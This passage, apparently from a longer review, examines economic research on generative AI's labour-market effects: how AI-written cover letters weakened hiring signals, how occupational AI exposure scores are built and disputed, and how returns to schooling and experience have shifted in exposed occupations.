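Employers on the site appeared to give less weight to tailored letters after the tool arrived. Before then, a letter one standard deviation better tailored was associated with about half a percentage point more chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer), compared with an average chance of around 7 per cent. Cui and colleagues found that this advantage fell by 52 per cent after the tool arrived, and that the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The drop began in the first month and was larger among employers who had hired on the site before (51 per cent) than among those who had not (29 per cent). The change affected all groups of employers, so this is a before-and-after comparison, and GPT-4 had come out so recently that it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the site's own tool.

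Applicants who wrote their own letters also lost out. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and the advantage of a tailored letter fell by 36 per cent for letters written without it and by 70 per cent for letters written with it. The larger fall for AI letters suggests that employers recognised some of them. This may be why access to the tool raised callbacks only slightly, by 0.38 percentage points. Cui and his co-authors regard that estimate as suggestive because it doesn't hold up in their checks on parallel trends.

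Writing skill still had some value when workers revised the AI's letters. Most people sent the letter with little or no change, but better writers spent longer editing. When the same worker edited for one standard deviation longer, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. Workers may have edited longer when a job suited them, which could explain some of this difference.

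### Who gets hired when letters stop working

If good letters identified able workers, then losing that signal should hurt them and help others. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tried to measure these effects using coding jobs on the same site. Before language models spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding 26 dollars less, when bids ran from 30 to 250 dollars. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully, but it stopped doing so after language models spread.

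They then built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated it without letters. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19 per cent less often, those in the bottom fifth were hired 14 per cent more often, and wages fell by 5 per cent. In the model, able workers tend to charge more because doing the job costs them more, and without letters they have trouble convincing employers that they are worth it. On this account, AI substitutes for ability in hiring even if it doesn't change anyone's ability to write code.

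The simulation is an extreme case because it removes letters completely, whereas Cui and colleagues found that employers still gave tailoring about half its former weight when choosing whom to call back. It also holds fixed everything else AI might change, including how well people code. The researchers infer ability from the effort workers put into applications and the prices they bid, so who counts as the "top fifth" depends on whether the model's assumptions about why people write careful letters are correct. In the actual market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, bids or wages over the five months after the tool's release, but a short period with AI in a sixth of letters is a much weaker shock than the simulated one.

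After the tool arrived, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew 22 per cent stronger, but the link between the score and final offers did not change. In hiring, then, AI lowered the value of writing skill and seems to have raised the value of a documented record. That record may be a poor replacement, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability between workers. Newcomers also lack such a record, and a careful letter used to be one of the few ways they could make up for that.

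## How do researchers decide which occupations AI complements and which it replaces?

Most labour-market studies give each worker the AI exposure score of their occupation. The standard scores don't show whether employers would want more or fewer people in an exposed job. Researchers have tried several ways to determine this, but their methods can give opposite answers for the same occupation.

The labels "complement" and "replace" are about jobs more than skills. When economists say that AI complements an occupation, they usually mean that its workers are less likely to lose their jobs. AI could complement nursing in this sense and still narrow the gap between new and experienced nurses.

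### Building a score

The two most common scores both start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes roughly a thousand occupations by their tasks and the abilities they require.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, measure occupations' exposure to AI through the abilities they require. Survey respondents rated how closely each of ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten ratings. An occupation's score is the average exposure of all 52 abilities, weighted by how much the job uses each ability and how important it is to the job.

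As an invented example, suppose oral comprehension has an exposure of 5 and arm-hand steadiness an exposure of 1. A job that depends on them in a 9 to 1 ratio scores 4.6, and a job with a 3 to 7 ratio scores 2.2.

To measure exposure to language models, Felten and his co-authors count only language among their ten AI applications. Telemarketers rank first on this measure. The researchers point out that software could suggest lines to a telemarketer during a call, or a bot could make the call instead, and the score is the same either way. The language-only scores correlate at 0.979 with the original ones, which also count image generation and video games. The ranking therefore seems to depend much more on the abilities a job requires than on what a particular kind of AI can do.

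*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rates individual tasks. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double. The score does not distinguish between technology that assists workers and technology that displaces them. Human raters and GPT-4 gave the same rating to about two-thirds of tasks.

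The 0.5 rating for tasks that need extra software is a convention, and it strongly affects the scores. A job with two core tasks rated 1 and 0.5 and two minor tasks rated 0.5 and 0 scores 0.58. It would score 0.33 if tasks that need extra software counted for nothing, and 0.83 if they counted in full.

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven openly available AI models re-rate the O*NET tasks with current AI agents in mind, giving the models news and research extracts about each task. They then varied the credit given to tasks that need extra software and counted the American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

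| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Workers above 0.5, 2023 ratings | Workers above 0.5, new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Researchers have to judge how much unrealised potential to count as exposure today, because no data can settle it. The scores of individual occupations can also change a lot. In a version that Mouchel and his co-authors fitted to data on how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and that for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

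### Adjusting for the conditions of work

One way to add direction is to ask whether society would let AI do the job unsupervised. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), give each occupation a complementarity score, θ, between 0 and 1. It is the average of six components:

- face-to-face contact and public speaking
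- responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health
- outdoor work and physical closeness to others
- how serious errors are, and how often and how freely the worker makes decisions
- how unstructured the work is and how little of it machines already do
- the schooling and training the job requires

They then scale down Felten's score:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest θ, 0.31, and the adjustment leaves their exposure unchanged. Oral surgeons have the highest, 0.78, and the adjustment lowers their exposure by 47 per cent. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure before the adjustment, but lawyers have a much higher θ. Clerical workers have the highest adjusted exposure.

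The researchers acknowledge that they chose the components using their own judgement. The choice reflects today's attitudes, and they expect the adjustment to become less relevant if people come to trust AI with serious decisions. They also warn that a worker in a high-θ job who can't use AI may still lose out.

The sixth component of θ is required schooling, so occupations that need more education tend to count as more complementary by construction. If pay rises in high-θ occupations, it may be because AI complements them or because education has become more valuable for reasons unrelated to AI. A researcher testing whether AI complements schooling should at least leave that component out.

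### Core skills and side skills

Other schemes look at which parts of a job AI can do. Pizzinelli and his co-authors describe a rule by Gmyrek and colleagues, who score how far AI could automate each task in an occupation. An occupation is classed as open to automation if all its tasks score high. If the scores have a low average and vary widely, it is classed as open to augmentation, meaning that AI helps with some tasks and the worker does the rest.

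Auer, Köpfer and Švéda (2024), in *The rise of generative AI*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), make a similar distinction between core and side skills. If AI can do bookkeeping, it saves a doctor time on administration but threatens the bookkeeper's job. O*NET rates how important each of about 33 cognitive skills is to an occupation, and how difficult the occupation's version of the skill is on a scale from 0 to 6. Auer and his co-authors call the most important third of an occupation's skills "core" and the rest "side". They assume that AI has a single level of capability on the same scale, can do every skill at or below that level, and can do so only during the time that people work at a computer. Then:

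replacement = share of core skills that AI can do

complementarity = share of side skills that AI can do − share of core skills that AI can do

At a capability of 4, AI can do about 20 per cent of the core skills and 62 per cent of the side skills in the best-paid quarter of jobs, so complementarity is about 42 points. In the worst-paid quarter, it can do about 25 per cent of both, and complementarity is close to zero.

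An occupation's label therefore changes as AI improves. In the best-paid quarter, complementarity peaks at a capability of about 3.7, then falls sharply as AI becomes able to perform the core skills. Auer and his co-authors calculate that a capability of 3.6 would match the average exposure that Eloundou and colleagues found in 2023. AI has improved a lot since then, so on the model's assumptions complementarity may already be declining in the best-paid jobs.

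These results come from a simulation, not data on what happened to people's jobs. The assumption of a single capability is also crude, because it makes AI equally good at negotiation and mathematics.

### Delegating to AI or working with it

A third approach is to look at how people use AI. Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and classifies the conversations as automating or augmenting. In automating use, the person hands over the whole task, or only passes results such as error messages back to Claude. In augmenting use, the person works on the task with Claude, asks it to check their work, or learns from it.

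Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, combined these data with American survey records of hourly pay, controlling for workers' characteristics and the content of their jobs. The coefficient on total use was 0.5 per cent. When they split use into its two kinds, it was −2.3 per cent for automating use and +2.5 per cent for augmenting use. They describe each figure as the change in pay for 1 per cent more exposure, but that would mean doubling automating use goes with an 80 per cent cut in pay. The figures are more plausible as the change for a 2.7-fold increase in use, which is one unit on a log scale.

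The split looks like evidence that AI pays when it assists and costs when it replaces, but there are reasons to doubt it:

- The pay records are from 2024 and Anthropic released the conversation data in early 2025. The regression compares occupations at one point in time, so well-paid people may simply use Claude more collaboratively.
- Occupations with a lot of automating use also have a lot of augmenting use. If both rise in the same proportion, the two coefficients nearly cancel out. The result therefore depends on the mix of the two, which differs much less between most occupations than the amount of use does.
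- A lawyer who has Claude draft a whole letter counts as automating, but may keep the job and take on more clients.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) sorts inventions in the same way, by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. A patent counts as automation if it resembles an occupation's tasks, and as augmentation if it resembles the detailed job titles that the US census lists under that occupation, which reflect its specialities and products. The data cover eight decades, far longer than any chatbot data. But a patent for a tool that helps accountants with reconciliations would resemble that task as closely as a patent for a tool that does it alone, so both could count as automation. Here too, occupations with more exposure to one kind of invention tend to have more exposure to the other, as Eloundou and her co-authors note.

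### Which tasks are left

Autor and Thompson argue that counting the tasks AI takes over can't predict pay, because the effect depends on how much expertise those tasks require compared with the rest of the job. Suppose a job has three tasks that require expertise of 2, 5 and 8. Each worker must be able to do all three, so only people with expertise of 8 or more can do the job. If a machine takes over the easiest task, the average expertise of the remaining work rises from 5 to 6.5, and workers spend more of their time on tasks that fewer people can do. If it takes over the hardest task, the average falls to 3.5 and anyone with expertise of 5 or more can enter. Pay then falls, and employment can rise.

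In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers. Knowing the streets used to set drivers apart, but satellite navigation made that knowledge common, so wages fell and many more people became drivers.

To test the argument, they needed a measure of expertise that didn't depend on their own opinion of each task, so they used the words in the task descriptions. A task counts as more expert if its description contains words that are rare in general writing and occur mostly in one field, such as engineering or plumbing. Occupations with more expert tasks by this measure do pay more. The researchers then compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained.

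Relative pay fell in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, and rose in those that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction. Occupations whose total number of tasks grew had higher pay and more employment. Autor and Thompson conclude that a change in expertise acts like a change in the supply of qualified workers, while a change in the number of tasks acts like a change in demand.

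Applying this to AI requires knowing which tasks it will remove from a job altogether. Exposure scores don't identify those tasks, since a task counts as fully exposed if AI halves the time it takes. If a worker still has to check the AI's draft, the job may require as much expertise as before.

### Two labels for bookkeepers

In the BIS model, AI that can do bookkeeping replaces bookkeepers, because bookkeeping is a core skill for them. Under Autor and Thompson's argument, the effect depends on what is left for the bookkeeper to do.

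If AI records transactions and prepares routine accounts while people still investigate the discrepancies, the remaining work is more expert, so pay should rise and employment should fall. This happened to accounting clerks after computers arrived. Classifying them as "replaced" would have captured the fall in their employment but missed the rise in their pay.

If AI instead investigates the discrepancies and people chase missing receipts, the expertise argument predicts lower pay and more employment. The label "replaced" would then fit the fall in the skill's value but not the rise in employment. Because a single label can't describe both outcomes, a study that uses it to predict pay may reach a different conclusion from one that uses it to predict employment.

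### Whose use the chat logs record

Scores based on actual use don't require researchers to guess what AI can do, but they depend on who uses the platform. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 per cent of individuals' conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of companies' use, but 3.4 per cent of American employment. Food preparation accounts for 8.8 per cent of employment and 0.7 per cent of conversations.

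They tested how much this matters by building ten versions of the same score. All ten used Eloundou's task ratings, but the usage data came from Claude at different dates, from Claude's individual or company customers, or from Microsoft's Copilot. In otherwise identical regressions, the estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. Switching from individual to company data on Claude use reversed the sign of the estimate.

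They then adjusted for the mix of occupations by dividing each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of the platform's conversations to its share of employment, which is about 9 for computer occupations. The estimated effect shrank by 42 per cent with Copilot data and by 93 per cent with Claude data. The adjustment can't correct for differences within an occupation, such as the most able programmers using Claude more.

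Chat logs also tend to miss replacement. Someone who has lost a job to AI no longer appears in the data as a worker using it, so Yin and Ogut think the logs better capture how AI helps the people who still use it. A large share of augmenting conversations is therefore weak evidence that AI mostly complements workers.

Anthropic's measure of use also depends on the older scores. According to Mouchel and colleagues, a task counts only if Claude users do it often enough and Eloundou's team gave it at least 0.5, so some agreement between the two measures is guaranteed. Anthropic's measure also gives automating use up to twice the weight of augmenting use, so a high score already reflects a judgement about whether AI replaces or complements workers.

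### Mostly a measure of cognitive work

Agreement between other scores can be misleading for a similar reason. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that measures built from O*NET share its errors. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares six measures across broad types of work and finds that they don't always agree. A 2017 measure rates practical and clerical jobs as most exposed, a 2020 measure based on patents rates practical and investigative jobs as most exposed, and an earlier index by Felten's team shows little difference between types. O*NET also describes American jobs. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) finds that exposure in low-income countries is about 0.8 US standard deviations below that in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks.

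In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) used ten O*NET items, such as caring for others, negotiating and resolving conflicts, to build an index of how much each of 746 occupations depends on relationships with people. The index correlated positively with all three AI exposure scores he tested, at 0.40 for Eloundou's and 0.48 and 0.54 for Felten's two. More relational jobs therefore tended to have higher exposure, which suggests that the scores do not treat relational work as hard for AI.

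Exposure scores are associated with relational work because professional jobs tend to involve both complex thinking and work with people. When Wong controlled for cognitive complexity, the association fell to 0.05 for Eloundou's score, no longer significant, and to 0.10 and 0.22 for Felten's. These figures depend on which items go into the complexity index, and a narrower index raised the figure for Eloundou's score to about 0.15. Even so, the scores mostly track cognitive complexity and add little information about relational work. Nurses and primary school teachers are as highly exposed as office clerks and paralegals, although their jobs depend much more on contact with people.

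Wong's measure of cognitive complexity has a correlation of 0.78 with the logarithm of pay, so any comparison between more and less exposed occupations is largely one between well-paid thinking jobs and the rest. If demand for office professionals fell for some other reason, such as higher interest rates, the fall could look like an effect of AI.

Wong goes further and argues that AI can never replace relational work, because no training data contain the experience behind it. His correlations don't test this claim, and his index may not reliably show which jobs are safe. It rates customer service representatives as highly relational, yet his opening example is IKEA, where a chatbot came to resolve about 47 per cent of customer inquiries and the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design consultants.

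## Has AI changed what schooling and experience are worth in exposed occupations?

In the American occupations most exposed to AI, a year of schooling has raised pay slightly less since the release of ChatGPT, and a year of experience early in a career has raised it slightly more. These findings come from Levy Yeyati and colleagues, whose regression an earlier section examined in detail. The schooling result depends on how researchers treat very high earners, whose exact pay the US government does not publish. The experience result depends less on that and more on how exposure is measured. Other American data also show pay doing worst in junior jobs, but the evidence on graduates is mixed.

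### What the model predicts

In the model set out earlier, which pools a worker's codified knowledge with the machine's, the return to a year of schooling has three parts:

return to schooling = λ × θ × h

Here λ is the proportion by which another year of schooling raises the worker's own codified knowledge, θ is the share of pay that comes from the pool, and h is the worker's share of that pool. When AI adds to the pool, h falls. If the elasticity of substitution between the pool and tacit knowledge, σ, is below 1, as the researchers assume, θ falls too.

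For experience, the formula is:

return to experience = (1 − θ) × g − k

Another year of practice increases tacit knowledge by a proportion g, which is large for beginners and small for veterans. The last term, k, is the value that a year spent learning routines loses because AI has made those routines obsolete.

All figures in this example are invented. Suppose a worker has equal amounts of codified and tacit knowledge, AI doubles the pool, and σ is 0.5. λ is 12 per cent, g is 6 per cent after three years of work and 1 per cent after twenty-five, and k is 0.3 log points.

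| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| θ, share of pay from the pool | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| h, worker's share of the pool | 1 | 1/2 |
| Return to a year of schooling (log points) | 6 | 2 |
| Return to a year of experience, after 3 years | 3 | 3.7 |
| Return to a year of experience, after 25 years | 0.5 | 0.37 |

The theory predicts a late-career fall only if k is large enough, and nobody can observe k, so finding such a fall in real data is weak support for the theory.

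The early-career rise is a better test, because some rival theories predict the opposite. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors cite a model by Ide and Talamas that has a single kind of knowledge, and in which AI that only assists people helps the least knowledgeable most. If experience stands for knowledge, that model implies that pay rises less with experience throughout a career.

### What happened to pay

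The data come from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. The main comparison uses 315,930 pay records from the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers, accountants and lawyers, and the quarter least exposed, such as truck drivers, cleaners and waiters. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Return to one more year of | Change in exposed occupations (log points) | 95 per cent interval |
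|---|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.55 | −0.92 to −0.18 |
| Experience, after 3 years | +0.26 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| Experience, after 15 years | +0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| Experience, after 25 years | −0.12 | −0.20 to −0.04 |

These changes are small. In exposed occupations, four more years of schooling used to go with about 30 log points more pay, and now go with about 28. Before the release, a worker with 25 years of experience earned 26.8 log points more than one with 5 years, and the estimates imply that this gap grew by about 1 log point.

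The quadratic in experience forces the change to follow a straight line, which crosses zero at 18.1 years of experience (standard error 2.1). The change falls from +0.26 at 3 years to −0.12 at 25 years, or about 0.017 a year, so with these rounded figures it reaches zero about 15 years after the 3-year mark, at 18 years.

The estimated effect on pay in exposed occupations is negative at every level of experience, but the loss is smallest at 18.1 years. An extra year of experience is worth more than it used to be up to that point and less afterwards. A worker in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience earns 3.2 log points less than they would have if their pay had followed the path in the least exposed occupations. Combining this with the experience estimates gives a loss of about 6 log points for a newcomer with the same schooling, 3 for a worker with 18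 years of experience, and 5.5 for one with 35.

Early years of experience now bring a larger return, and the position of workers who don't yet have them has worsened relative to mid-career colleagues. AI therefore appears to complement experience over the first half of a career, although Levy Yeyati and his co-authors describe the profile as rotating in favour of less experienced workers. Among the American support agents, the AI assistant had the opposite effect on output, as new agents caught up with experienced ones.

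The quadratic makes these figures look more precise than they are. With more flexible curves, estimates of the early-career rise range from 0.21 to 0.37 log points, but none is significantly different from zero. The crossing point ranges from 13.4 to 19.3 years. The late-career fall is clear only from about 30 to 35 years of experience.

### Reasons to doubt that AI caused the change

The pandemic and the large layoffs at technology firms in 2022 and 2023 do not explain the results. The researchers find no effect when they date the release to January 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Leaving out computer and mathematical occupations only changes the schooling estimate from −0.55 to −0.49.

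The timing is harder to reconcile with an effect of AI. In the first twelve months after the release, the return to schooling in exposed occupations was 0.91 log points lower, relative to other occupations, than in the year before. The difference shrank to 0.35 in the second year and 0.12 in the third, then rose to 1.01 from November 2025. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.33, so some of this variation is noise. But AI use at work grew throughout the period, and an effect of AI should have grown with it. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors rely on the average and don't interpret the yearly pattern.

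The effect doesn't grow steadily with exposure either. When they divide occupations into fifths by exposure, the return to schooling falls by 0.47, 0.48, 0.30 and 0.61 log points in the second to fifth groups, relative to the least exposed. They attribute the large falls at low exposure to a trend that began before ChatGPT.

They also rebuilt the exposure index from single AI applications. The return to schooling fell by 0.70 log points with exposure to image generation, but by only 0.14 (standard error 0.16) with exposure to language modelling. ChatGPT was a language model, so a theory based on codified knowledge becoming easier to obtain should fit best with the language measure. That measure reproduces the early-career rise in the return to experience (+0.33), but the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues do not (+0.06). With those ratings, the schooling estimate is −0.42. The researchers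 call the results for single applications exploratory.

They also calculated how large a departure from parallel trends would make the first-year estimates consistent with no effect, expressed as a multiple of the largest departure before the release. For schooling, the multiple is 0.7 at the 95 per cent confidence level and 1.1 at the 90 per cent level, which leaves some margin. For experience after three years, it is 0.1 and 0.3, so the early-career rise depends heavily on the parallel trends assumption.

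### Pay above the cap

Levy Yeyati and his co-authors report that a 2026 working paper by Absawy of Reichman University used the same survey and also compared occupations by AI exposure, but found that the education premium had risen. They suspect the disagreement comes partly from top-coding, which hides the exact pay of very high earners to protect their privacy.

Until March 2023 the Census Bureau recorded any weekly pay above $2,884.61, about $150,000 a year, as exactly that amount. In April 2023 it began a year-long switch to recording high earners' pay as the average for the top 3 per cent of earners, recalculated every month. High earners' recorded pay therefore jumped even if their actual pay did not.

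The cap on recorded pay affects 11.5 per cent of records in the most exposed occupations and 0.7 per cent in the least exposed. Within exposed occupations, it affects 19 per cent of people with postgraduate degrees and under 3 per cent of those who stopped at high school. If the figure recorded for capped earners rose from $2,885 to a hypothetical $4,300 (40 log points), average recorded pay would rise by about 7.6 log points among postgraduates and 1 among those who stopped at high school, even if nobody had received a raise. Because the two groups are roughly six years of schooling apart, the return to each year would appear to rise by about 1.1 log points, twice the size of the estimated fall.

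For workers whose recorded pay is capped, Levy Yeyati and his co-authors use only the fact that each earned at least a certain amount. They account for the unobserved pay by assuming that log pay is normally distributed around the level their regression predicts. When they instead take the Census Bureau's new figures at face value, the fall in the return to schooling shrinks from 0.55 to 0.09 log points, and the return is higher than before the release in two of the four years after it.

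Levy Yeyati and his co-authors consider this test too harsh. After April 2023 it gives every capped worker in a given month the same pay, whatever their schooling, so it removes any return to schooling among the highest earners. But the test keeps their correction for the years before the change. Taking the old cap literally as well would understate graduates' pay in those years, which could turn the small remaining fall into a rise. This may explain Absawy's result, although they did not rerun Absawy's analysis.

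The paper's better test applies the old cap of $2,884.61 to every month from 2018 to 2026, so that the rule change can't affect the results. The return to schooling then falls by 0.53 log points. It falls by 0.40 with a cap of $2,500 and by 0.45 with a cap of $2,000. The new rule is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall.

This evidence does not settle what happened to the best-paid graduates. Any fixed cap on recorded pay hides how much they earn, and it affects more of them each year as wages rise. If their pay pulled away from everyone else's after 2022, the bell curve could miss it. There is good evidence that schooling lost some value among people earning less than about $150,000 a year, but the evidence is much weaker above that.

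Top-coding matters less for experience. With top-coded values taken at face value, the return to experience after three years rises by 0.40 log points instead of 0.26, and the return after twenty-five years falls by 0.10 instead of 0.12.

### Who still holds these jobs

Young workers' employment has fallen in exposed occupations, so those who remain may be unusually able. If so, part of the change in measured returns to schooling and experience could reflect a change in who is employed rather than in what employers pay for a given skill.

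Levy Yeyati and his co-authors reply that the makeup of exposed occupations barely changed in the ways they can measure. Relative to the least exposed occupations, average schooling rose by 0.02 years, which is indistinguishable from zero, average age rose by 0.3 years, and the share of workers under 30 fell by 1.4 percentage points. This fall began before ChatGPT was released. Across occupations, changes in average schooling and experience are unrelated to exposure.

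This reply covers only what the survey records, and they concede that workers' ability could have changed without being measured. One recorded trait did change. The share of married workers rose by 2.5 percentage points more in exposed occupations, a difference about five times its standard error. They control for marriage, but the shift suggests that the workforce changed in ways that average schooling and age don't capture.

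The direction of the bias depends on how employers cut back. If they hire fewer beginners and choose the ablest, newcomers' average pay goes up. This narrows the pay gap between newcomers and people a few years ahead, so the estimated rise in the return to early experience is too small. If employers hire as before but dismiss the weakest juniors after two or three years, average pay at that stage goes up, and the estimate is too large.

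There is some evidence of reduced hiring. Davis's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* cites work by his colleague Tyler Atkinson at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who attributes the fall in employment among under-25s in AI-exposed work to a low job-finding rate rather than layoffs. This suggests that selection more likely hid part of the early-career rise than created it.

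The survey asks people about their earnings twice, a year apart, so researchers could remove much of the problem by comparing each person's pay at the two points. This comparison would use fewer records and miss people who moved house or lost their jobs.

The return to schooling could also fall even if schooling remained just as useful. Degrees, like cover letters, are partly a signal of ability. If AI changed how quickly employers learn what a worker can do, they might rely less on degrees. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors acknowledge that their data can't separate this explanation from AI making codified knowledge easier to obtain.

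### Pay in junior and senior jobs

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, looked at rank within a firm instead of years of work. They used records from Revelio, which compiles online CVs and job advertisements, for American firms in knowledge-intensive services such as finance and information. They compared occupations with different exposure to AI inside the same firm and year, and followed starting pay in new positions up to June 2026.

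The comparison below is between an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure and one at the 10th, in 2026.

| Level of the position | Change in starting pay |
|---|---|
| Junior | −7.5% |
| Middle | −3.2% |
| Senior | −1.8% (not significant) |

AI exposure thus widened the pay gap between junior and senior positions, which makes AI a complement to seniority in the sense used here. Azar and colleagues estimated each level separately, so the insignificant result for seniors doesn't by itself prove that they did better than juniors, but the estimates get smaller with each step up in seniority. In the American survey, newcomers similarly lost about 3 log points more than mid-career workers.

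The two sources seem to conflict on late-career workers. The survey shows large losses for people with 35 years of experience, while Azar and his co-authors find no significant loss in senior positions at any age. Among people in junior positions, however, they estimate the largest fall in pay for those over 40. The survey doesn't record rank, so its late-career losses may fall mainly on older people in low-ranking jobs. If so, the cause may be that these people struggle to find other work, rather than that AI has made expert knowledge obsolete.

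The study offers some support for this. Direct moves from one employer to another fell by 2.8 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure, more than a quarter of their earlier level, while moves out of work did not rise. Workers often get raises by changing employer or threatening to, so fewer openings can hold pay down without anyone losing a job.

Selection may affect this result too. Controlling for new hires' sex, race, education and experience only moves the main coefficient from −0.140 to −0.132, but their unmeasured ability could still have changed. Revelio also estimates most starting pay from job titles, locations and other sources. The coefficient is still −0.105 for pay stated in job advertisements, so the estimation method did not create the fall. The fall is smaller in government wage data, at 4.9 per cent by 2025, and its size depends a good deal on how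 the researchers weight occupations.

### The college premium

The same three economists studied the pay gap between graduates and other workers, in work whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*. They report that the log premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, which means graduates went from earning about 87 per cent more than other workers to about 78 per cent more. They use a supply-and-demand method like the canonical model described earlier to calculate how much of the fall the supply of graduates can explain. From the remainder they infer a drop in relative demand for graduates, which they say is the first sustained one in a series that goes back to 1914.

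They attribute about 28 per cent of the 0.051 fall in the graduate premium, or 0.014, to AI exposure. Going from no exposure to full exposure lowered pay by 0.086 by 2026. For both figures to hold, graduates' average exposure score must be about 0.17 higher than other workers', since 0.17 × 0.086 is roughly 0.014.

This part of the fall arises because graduates work in occupations where pay growth has slowed. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors instead measure a smaller reward for schooling among people in the same occupation. The two effects can add up, but neither study measures both.

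Azar and his co-authors describe their accounting as noncausal, and the blogger who posted the abstract doubts that AI is driving the change. McKay (2025) explains in *What happened to the college wage premium?* that the premium had stopped growing years before ChatGPT, because demand for graduates had slowed relative to demand for people with a high school education. Whatever slowed demand before 2022 may have continued afterwards, and Azar's method counts everything that supply can't explain as demand. Even if the whole 28 per cent were due to AI, most of the recent fall would have other causes.

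### Occupations where experience pays

Davis tested the interaction between AI and experience using one observation for each of 205 occupations. He first calculated each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds that of entry-level workers. The median premium is 40 per cent, but it is under 10 per cent for fast-food cooks and over 100 per cent for lawyers. He then regressed pay growth since late 2022 on exposure and on exposure × experience premium.

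Without the interaction, exposure had no relationship with pay growth. With it, one standard deviation more exposure went with these changes in annual pay growth:

- 0.28 percentage points lower in an occupation with no experience premium
- 0.05 points lower at the median premium, which is indistinguishable from zero
- 0.2 points higher at the 90th percentile of the premium

On these figures, the effect changes sign at an experience premium of about 49 per cent. Davis concludes that AI replaces entry-level workers, complements experienced ones, and is raising the returns to experience in exposed occupations.

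The last step doesn't follow from his regression. He shows that pay grew faster in exposed occupations that already rewarded experience well. But pay could have grown equally fast for everyone in those occupations, leaving the return to experience unchanged. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors measure that return directly and find a rise early in the career and a fall later.

A change in the mix of workers could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose the share of entry-level workers falls from 30 to 28.6 per cent, the same 1.4-point drop the survey shows for under-30s. If experienced workers earn twice as much as beginners, average pay rises by 0.8 per cent without a raise for anyone. If they earn only 10 per cent more, it rises by 0.1 per cent. Spread over three years, the gap is about 0.2 percentage points a year. Davis's estimates imply a gap of about 0.5 points a year between occupations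 whose experience premiums differ this much, so a falling share of juniors could explain a good part of his result but probably not all of it.

### Advertised pay in Beijing

The Beijing study points in the same direction as the American one on schooling, but it adds little evidence. Its large negative coefficient on exposure × education, which He and colleagues interpret as a sign that AI helps less educated workers and hurts those with master's degrees or more, comes mostly from years before ChatGPT, as explained earlier. The coefficient also shrinks and loses significance in a before-and-after comparison.

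The coefficient, −1.286, is also too large to be a plausible effect on pay. It implies that in a neighbourhood whose education level is one standard deviation below average, one standard deviation more exposure multiplies advertised pay by about eight. The cause may be how the study handles places with few advertisements. It has data for about 1,380 neighbourhoods, including rural ones, in each of seven years. The researchers don't say how they treated neighbourhoods with no advertisements. If they entered zeros, pay, education and exposure would all be zero together, which could produce large positive coefficients on exposure and education and a large negative one on their product.

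Their measure of education has a similar weakness. It uses the years of schooling that job advertisements ask for, and counts an advertisement that states no requirement as zero years. A neighbourhood can therefore appear less educated because its employers don't state a requirement.

The effect on average pay also weakened. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with pay about 19 log points lower in 2023 (p = 0.033) and 10 lower in 2024 (p = 0.119). He and his co-authors suggest that workers may have adjusted by changing jobs or learning new skills, but with two years of data after the release, chance explains the weakening equally well.

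### Earlier AI in Germany

Two German studies cover a period mostly or entirely before ChatGPT, when AI at work meant tools such as image recognition and prediction software. *Artificial Intelligence, Tasks, Skills and Wages* (Engberg, Koch and colleagues, 2023) tracks individual workers' pay from 2010 to 2017. An occupation's exposure score rises as AI improves at the abilities the occupation uses, so the study can compare the same worker's pay as the score changes.

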